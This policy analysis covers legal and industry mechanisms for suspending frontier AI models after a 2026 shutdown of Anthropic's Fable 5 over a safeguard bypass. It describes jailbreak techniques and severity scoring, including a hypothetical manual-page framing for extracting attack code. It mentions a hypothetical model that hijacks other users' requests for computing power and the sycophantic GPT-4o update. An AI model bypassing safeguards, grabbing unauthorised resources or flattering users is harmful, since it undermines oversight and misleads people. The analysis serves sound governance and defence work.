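The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, also suggests that current law does not cover remote use. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that may already exist.

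Other statutes would not obviously have served Commerce better. The Treasury's sanctions powers reach some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Trump administration had abandoned the Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export control list.

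Judging by the published arguments, Commerce had a good legal claim to control foreign employees' access to the model's weights but a weak claim to control what customers did through an app or an API. Restricting access to the weights, its legally safest option, would have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the model but done nothing about the misuse that worried officials.

### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

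A court might have settled the question in a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed in federal district court in Washington. Legion planned to seek an injunction against enforcement of the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export and emergency-powers law. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

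Legion had to challenge the government's powers partly because Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual statute on court review of agency action. A company has to show that Commerce went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution, and it is not enough to argue that Commerce weighed the evidence badly.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

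Legion might not have obtained a ruling even if it had persisted. US courts decide only live disputes, and an agency can end a dispute by giving way. In an earlier case, the State Department had a policy of refusing one applicant's requests for licences to export defence goods. After the applicant appealed, the department said it would end the policy within fourteen days. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the appeal as moot, although lawyers had already briefed and argued it, and vacated the lower court's judgment. Courts make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties, but Legion would have had to show that it could expect another such order.

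Commerce's theory therefore remains untested, and Kessler has indicated that BIS could use it again. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, so developers may feel pressure to follow it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a power designed for such restrictions in Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September, and the bill was still before Congress in late October.

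Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary would have to find that the model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

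- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, a few minor, already known software flaws would not have met them. If David Sacks was right that the bypass made a cyberweapon possible, the bypass might have met them. Lutnick would have had to commit to a claim about the scale of the harm, although the definition would not have settled the disagreement.

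It is unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that weaker public models could do the same things, would succeed under the bill. The weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", which seems to exclude anything a rival public model offers. But a separate exemption covers information only if people can find it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival chatbot's answers would not count. The point needs settling because most leading models have close competitors, so a developer could raise this defence almost every time.

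The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since only the risk has to be present, the definition leaves room for a Secretary to argue that a model posing a serious risk today qualifies even if nobody is preparing an attack. A court might still insist on the everyday meaning of "imminent".

The bill would also provide a more reliable source of warnings than a chief executive's telephone call. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that identified an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The verifier would be the closest equivalent to the incident commander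 at a wildfire, who is near the hazard and has a duty to report it. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

An emergency order would start as a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue after only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, without a technical assessment. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must write down the factual basis and the main reasons. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if Commerce has published methods for making one, and Section 8 does not require it to publish any. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who has no veto.

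The developer would normally receive notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before a provisional order. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the chance to fix the problem. Section 8 sets no minimum notice period, so a Secretary might argue that a call with a 90-minute deadline, like the one Anthropic reportedly received on 12 June, was enough notice.

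The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill leaves undefined. Putting this burden on the government would protect the developer, since Anthropic spent the first days of the shutdown arguing against evidence that officials had described only verbally. But the hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses, and customers such as Legion would have no right to a hearing.

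No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one, except to hear claims that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That exception may not cover a developer who accepts the law but believes officials used it for revenge, a motive some of Anthropic's supporters suspected in June. After a final order, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to act quickly but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

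In return, developers would face a single procedure, because Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any such restriction imposed another way. But this rule covers only actions that officials take "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground, and Lutnick's stated ground in June was diversion to foreign military intelligence. An official who preferred to use export law could cite diversion again, and the developer would have to persuade a judge that the real reason was something else.

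The penalties are heavy enough to make a large developer comply first and argue afterwards. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, so ignoring an order for eighteen days, the length of the June controls, could cost up to $180 million. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face ten years in prison. A developer also could not argue in a penalty case that the final order was invalid, and would have to challenge the order directly.

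### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic proposed a much more cautious approach in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft's harm thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

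Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would have to decide whether the model was dangerous, whereas judges reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably. Anthropic's approach would protect a developer from a hostile administration, but it would also require a generalist judge to resolve a dispute that divided specialists in June.

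Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to how the court would weigh harms. The draft directs it to consider the damage a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the damage the public might suffer if the model stayed available. The objection has merit, though the court would presumably give that damage some weight when deciding whether the risk met the threshold. Calvin also argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

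The quality of the evidence is also a concern. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least burdensome audit at the lowest price. Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. If Bullock is right, a judge might welcome not having to defer to the evaluators.

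Anthropic had taken a bolder position in public. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed that it posed unacceptable risks. He also called for protection against political favouritism. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to the company's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". That seems a fair reading of the motive, and the fear is not foolish, but the same rules would also protect a reckless developer. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the state-law wording and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

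### Published criteria and a written finding

A third approach would leave the decision with the executive but require it to publish its criteria for restricting a model in advance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends that Commerce do this, and that it specify the capabilities that trigger a review, the line between a bug the developer can patch and a national-security emergency, the notice period, and the way to appeal. The June executive order relies on a classified benchmarking process, led by the National Security Agency, to decide which models the voluntary framework covers. Some technical details may need to stay secret, but developers need to know the standard in order to plan for it.

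The proposal would also have one agency judge the danger and another issue the order. BIS could act only on a written finding from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests frontier models under agreements with developers. CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it would have to grow before taking on this role. Companies may also stop sharing information with CAISI if it could be used to shut down their models.

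Before suspending public access to a model, the executive would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act allows three days for a similar notification. The proposed standard of proof looks too strict. It requires harm that has already begun, but officials in June were trying to prevent an attack, and no one has produced evidence that one was under way. The FAA keeps sightseers away from firefighting aircraft before any collision has happened. A standard of serious risk, with the same requirements for a written finding and notice to Congress, would suit an emergency power better.

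### Powers the European Union already has

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

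The procedure suits a slow problem better than a sudden one. The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can then legally bind the provider to any promises it offers. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. Anthropic also made promises to the US government in June, but it did so in private negotiations, and no statute defined what officials could demand.

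Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in a large part of the EU. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large online platforms and search engines to limit their contribution to the threat, initially for up to three months. The companies choose the measures themselves. The article covers only services that the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could therefore cover a chatbot or search engine that met those conditions, but not a model that businesses use through an API.

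### Acting before the facts are settled

An official who must act within hours will usually have little evidence. The FAA can accept this because fires are easy to confirm and a mistaken closure mostly just forces pilots to take a detour. A mistaken suspension of a leading AI model can stop work at thousands of companies, and a mistaken delay could leave a dangerous tool available to anyone with an account. The proposals differ mainly in which of these mistakes they make more likely in order to avoid the other.

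Requiring a court order first risks delay. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge with the Amazon report and whatever analysis officials had done since the previous day. Anthropic had not yet run the comparisons that became its best defence. A careful judge might well have wanted several days to decide, with Fable 5 still online. That delay would have done no harm if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said, but if Sacks was right, it would have given attackers time to use the bypass.

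The FRONTIER Act carries the opposite risk. Under the bill, courts would probably have played no part in the events of June. The table compares those events with the bill's deadlines, counting from the day the order took effect.

| Day | What happened in June 2026 | What the FRONTIER Act would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The export letter took effect | A provisional order takes effect and states its preliminary basis |
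| 3 | Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Both models were still offline | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 11 | Legion sued | Courts can hear only the permitted constitutional claims |
| 18 | Lutnick withdrew the controls | The hearing may still be pending |
| 40 | Fable 5 had been back for three weeks | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
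| 45 | | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |

Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have taken until day 30 to decide. A provisional order that the Secretary lifts on day 18 never becomes final, so no court would examine the evidence for it. In this respect the bill offers less recourse than export law, under which Legion could at least sue and prepare to ask for an injunction. Congress could narrow the gap by letting a judge suspend a provisional order when the Secretary can show no credible evidence for it. Checking for credible evidence would take much less time than deciding whether the model is dangerous.

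Anthropic would still have been better off in other ways, because it would have had a written account of the suspected risk on the first day and a right to see the evidence once it asked for a hearing. Both protections can take effect before a short order expires, whereas a full trial would take too long.

Technical testing can be just as quick. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days. A US government tester could have tried the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and on weaker public models over the weekend of 13 June. Officials and Anthropic would then have had the same results to discuss, even if they still disagreed about how much danger was acceptable.

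## Restrictions that AI developers impose themselves

The company that runs a hosted model can restrict it without a statute, a hearing or a finding of danger, although its customers may object and it may have promised them a minimum level of service in their contracts.

### A plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described how a developer could prepare to respond if a model proved dangerous after release. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and found very little public work on the problem. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, such as connecting it to tools that let it work unsupervised.

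A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups:

- limits on users, such as blocking accounts or keeping a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- limits on capabilities or features, such as filtering out dangerous answers or preventing customers from retraining the model;
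- limits on use, such as banning high-stakes applications or stopping the model from browsing the web;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these restrictions to suit the danger. A cap on prompts would slow down someone mass-producing disinformation. It would hardly hinder someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen, so a filter on answers suits that case better.

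The plan has four stages, adapted from how companies handle computer break-ins. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and decides who may act. One suggested threshold is evidence that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model until it had fixed the problem. Customers in fields such as emergency services would agree beforehand on a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

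Monitoring combines automatic checks on prompts and answers with repeated testing, user reports and news coverage. The developer has to keep false alarms down, because staff who see too many start to ignore real alarms.

In the execution stage, the company confirms how serious the incident is, contains it and then repairs the cause. Closing the account of the person designing the pathogen contains the incident, but repairing the model so that it no longer helps anyone design one may take much longer. The company also alerts government agencies and any competitors whose models might have the same fault.

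For recovery, the return of a model to service, O'Brien and colleagues want extensive tests of the repair, ideally by outsiders, and a review of why the company missed the danger. They set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

Their invented incidents show how quickly they expect a company to act. In one, a model hacks into other users' requests at night to get more computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's written plan allows. The FAA gives its regional managers similar discretion for fires and gas leaks. In another incident, a company caps prompts per hour after attackers use its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country, and lifts the cap several months later, once it has identified them. No restriction in these incidents has an end date set in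 advance; each lasts until the company has dealt with the cause, and in the hacking case the company keeps the model offline permanently.

The plan applies only to models whose developers control access. O'Brien and colleagues considered such restrictions "largely unenforceable" on open-weight models.

### The pressure to keep a model running

A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue at once and may have to refund customers. Some customers will move to a competitor and stay there. A developer whose contracts promise a minimum uptime may also feel pressure to restore the model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing an exception for emergencies into such contracts.

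Withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer a developer waits, because more businesses come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had begun producing abusive messages, after 16 hours. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it, so these withdrawals are weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that many of its customers' products depend on.

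A cautious developer that withdraws a model also loses customers to less cautious rivals. It may doubt that the withdrawal will achieve much if an open-weight model is likely to reach the same level of ability within months. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition will also tempt companies to play down risks before release and rely on corrections afterwards.

They suggest penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model, and a mutual insurance fund like the clubs shipowners use to insure one another. The fund would cover part of a member's losses when the member had to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict payout rules, since a company that expects compensation has less reason to test carefully before release.

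### What developers have adopted since

Developers have adopted much of the preparation stage, at least on paper. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets extra scrutiny or safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among the features that company policies share. Under these commitments, a developer stops deploying a model if a worrying capability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready.

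Anthropic's safeguards now resemble the 2023 plan quite closely. Its 2025 report on a new tier of protections lists classifiers, monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who find flaws, intelligence about attackers and a rapid-response process.

Monitoring has advanced furthest technically. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers a user, the system prompts it to assess the conversation and record whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

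These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. Even a 1% error rate would produce 100,000 false alarms from ten million harmless conversations, so the urgency rating helps staff decide which flagged conversations to read. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Arrangements between companies and outsiders are less developed. In a 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum was still trying to separate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often conflate. Researchers who discover a jailbreak depend largely on the developer's goodwill. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for a fix and do not guarantee to act. Gleave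 runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so researchers without those contacts would presumably fare worse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

### A scheduled restriction and a sudden one

Chinese chatbot companies imposed a planned restriction during the national university entrance exam, which more than 13 million students took between 7 and 10 June 2025. A student who smuggled a phone into the hall could have photographed a question and asked a chatbot for the answer.

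Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but would not answer questions about test papers, and Qwen's reply gave the dates of the freeze. The companies restricted one feature for a few days and for a stated reason, much as the FAA closes the airspace over a stadium. The exam timetable also set the end of the restriction in advance.

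The restriction still affected people with no connection to the exam. The Guardian quoted a Weibo user who complained about having to download ChatGPT again because DeepSeek no longer accepted pictures. That user had found a substitute within days, but candidates in an exam hall had less time to look for one. Switching to another popular Chinese chatbot would often not have helped, because several leading companies acted at the same time.

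In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without a timetable. The update, which finished rolling out on Friday 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. After watching the reaction for two days, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation late on Sunday, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

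In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. The episode followed the 2023 plan fairly well from monitoring onwards, with a quick measure to contain the harm and then a slower repair. It was an easy case, because OpenAI had the older version ready and users lost little by going back to it. Withdrawing a model because of a valuable capability that no other model has would be much harder.

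In 2026, Anthropic preferred to restrict models from the day of release. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and gave it only to the members of Project Glasswing, which include Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block even some legitimate security work, such as penetration testing, where specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. It says it expects to keep blocking this work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. This restriction is temporary but has no end date, so a security firm waiting for access cannot plan for when it will get it.

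### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how serious the bypass of Fable 5 was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version shortly after the model returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

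An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

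Suppose a tester finds that a model will write working attacks on websites if the user presents each request as a missing page from a training manual. The table gives a rough assessment of this hypothetical jailbreak.

| Criterion | Facts of the invented case | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacks save a specialist several hours, but half of them fail and only a specialist can tell which | Middling |
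| Breadth | The wording works on four types of website flaw but not on other stages of an attack | Middling |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | High |
| Discoverability | The tester has posted the wording on a public forum | Full |

The jailbreak's total score would probably put it at CJS-3. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks. If the tester had needed months to find the wording and had told only the developer, the discoverability score would drop to zero, which might lower the level.

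Capability gain matters more than the other criteria. If weaker public models could write the same attacks, the hypothetical jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. The assessor would then stop and record CJS-0, even though the jailbreak's wording was public and easy to use. If the capability gain score is above zero, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

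Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it means that a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the public is no safer. The scale also builds in the argument Anthropic made in June. If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the bypass would score at or near zero. Officials who disagreed with that argument have little reason to accept the scale without changes.

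*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a different set of criteria for the government to use. Like Anthropic's, they include how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how easily it could spread. They also include depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. On this criterion, the British testers' bypass of Fable 5 would have become more serious once it worked for several steps in a row.

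A severity rating is useful mainly if it determines how the developer responds. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company that waited for such evidence would be acting after the harm had begun. Anthropic gave no deadlines for the lower classes and did not say which level would justify taking a model offline.

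CNAS goes further, proposing that the government match its response to the assessed risk. The response could range from patching the single jailbreak, to repairing safeguards more widely and checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. Neither proposal yet requires an estimate of how long a restriction will last, as a fire agency's form does for an airspace closure.

Work on a common standard has continued. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system. It grades a jailbreak by what an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum based the system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

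### When only one company stops

A flight restriction applies to pilots whichever airline employs them, but a developer's pause applies only to its own model. If a developer with strong safeguards withdrew its model, a determined attacker could try one with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in tests of four leading models, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

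A pause by one company can still work if the danger comes from something only its model does. Similarly, OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update worked because the fault was in that update. But if several models have the same dangerous ability, their developers would all have to restrict it at about the same time, and in the United States an agreement to do so could be illegal.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that withdraws a product on its own initiative has made no such agreement, but competitors who agree to withhold their products have, and courts are hostile to agreements that limit supply. Such agreements may be illegal even when they are well intentioned. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, and refused to consider the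 defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so a common severity scale is much safer legally than a promise by several companies to suspend their models whenever a jailbreak reaches CJS-4.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks difficult to prove on public statements alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about calls to rivals during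 an emergency, which the 2023 plan relies on.

The companies disagree about whether they need legal protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify what companies may share about a jailbreak, such as the technique, the affected models and the fix. Such guidance would help less with a joint withdrawal, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators do not object.

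Developers can reduce the risk by deciding separately. One company could warn the others about a jailbreak and announce its own pause, and each of the others could then test its own model and decide whether to pause. This would take longer than an agreement, and a company that found the danger tolerable could keep its model available. A regulator with the power to order each company to stop would not need their agreement.

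## Defining what is restricted

A regulator that orders a company to restrict a model must define what the company has to stop doing. The FAA defines an ordinary TFR with a few numbers. An aircraft is inside the TFR if it is flying within a set radius of a centre point, between a floor and a ceiling altitude, and between a start and an end time. A pilot can check these with a chart, an altimeter and a watch. A controller on the ground will get the same answer, because the pilot's intentions matter only to the exceptions.

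A model has no position, so the nearest equivalents to the coordinates in a temporary flight restriction (TFR) are the model version, capability, user group, region, access channel and time. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow restrictions based on most of these. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for particular people, uses or channels, or only where a specified safeguard is missing. But a provider cannot measure most of these things directly and has to infer them, which limits how precise a restriction can be.

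### What a provider has to detect

A model's name does not reliably identify the system that is running. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update under the same name as the previous version. To restrict a version, a provider must record which weights, standing instructions and classifiers produced each answer, including answers from cloud companies that resell the model. Without that record, the provider may overlook an almost identical model sold under another name, or keep blocking a model it has already repaired.

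Regulators are usually worried about capability, which is the hardest item to detect. The provider has to infer from a request or a whole conversation what someone could do with the answer. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique resembled the code review that defenders ask for every day. A user can also split a forbidden job into steps that each look innocent. A classifier strict enough to catch such requests also blocks ordinary work.

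Restricting particular groups of users requires identifying them, and a provider may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. In June, a restriction based on nationality led Anthropic to cut off everyone, because it could not tell which users were foreign. A passport check would not have been enough, because a Canadian with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person under the export rules, while a Canadian tourist is. Organisations that have signed contracts are much easier to identify, although the provider may still not know which employee is using the system.

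Region is easier to determine than nationality, because every request comes from an internet address that usually indicates a country. But the address shows only where the connection enters the public internet. An American on holiday in Lisbon appears to be in Portugal, and an engineer in Lyon whose company routes its traffic through New Jersey appears to be in the United States. Anyone can deliberately appear to be in another country by using a cheap virtual private network.

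A provider can identify the access channel most reliably, since its app, its API and its resellers connect through different systems. It could keep the app running and close the API, through which an attacker can automate thousands of requests. However, a cloud company may run the model on its own servers and handle requests that the developer never sees. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer. That probably includes a cloud reseller that has been told of the order.

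The period of a restriction is easy to define except for jobs that are running or waiting when it starts. A model working as an agent may spend hours on one job. If the job started at noon and the restriction starts at 14:00, the provider must either let the job finish or stop it, perhaps leaving a customer's database half converted. Some customers submit requests in batches for the provider to process overnight, so an order should state whether the time of submission or the time of processing counts.

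Officials will want to combine several of these conditions, because each extra condition spares more people, but each also gives the provider another chance to make a mistake. For example, an order might cover only requests for attack code from outside the United States. If the provider's classifier recognises 95% of those requests, its location check places 90% of the senders correctly, and the two err independently, the provider will block 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of what the order targets. A third condition that it detects 90% of the time would reduce the share to 77%. A determined attacker will get through more often than these averages suggest, because evading any one check is enough.

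### A drone restriction that pilots could not locate

Aviation ran into the same problem on 16 January 2026, when the FAA issued NOTAM FDC 6/4375, a nationwide security restriction on drones. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026) reproduces the text. The FAA prohibited drones from flying within 3,000 feet to the side of, or 1,000 feet above, the facilities and "mobile assets" of the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including ground convoys and their escorts. A circle of that radius encloses about one square mile. Homeland Security runs the immigration agencies, whose officers often drive unmarked cars, so a pilot could know the size of the restricted area without knowing where it was.

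A pilot who violated the restriction could face criminal charges, fines and the loss of FAA certificates, and the government could destroy a drone that it considered a credible threat. Two days after issuing the notice, the FAA ordered its staff to refer every known TFR violation to the agency's lawyers and ruled out milder ways of resolving a case, according to *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* (Savino, 2026).

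The FAA had set moving restrictions before, around naval ships, which are easy to see, and around presidential motorcades, for which it publishes a notice in advance. A notice from October 2025 also covered mobile assets of the Defense and Energy departments. Savino describes that notice as a prohibition, but according to the ACLU's *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), the FAA only "strongly advised" drone pilots to keep their distance. The January notice added Homeland Security vehicles and made the 3,000-foot distance binding. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) noted that the FAA used the same dimensions for moving naval vessels.

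The restriction addressed a real danger. US marshals move high-risk prisoners, including cartel leaders, and the Justice Department had warned Congress since 2022 about drones interfering with federal operations on the move. Pilots objected mainly that they had no way to comply. DroneLife (2026) noted that they were used to restrictions with a set time and place, such as the one around the Super Bowl. Brandon Youngblood, a drone security specialist quoted by DroneXL, explained that the FAA could not map the restricted areas without revealing where federal agents were. Commercial UAV News (2026) added that a lawful flight could become unlawful partway through because a federal car had driven up.

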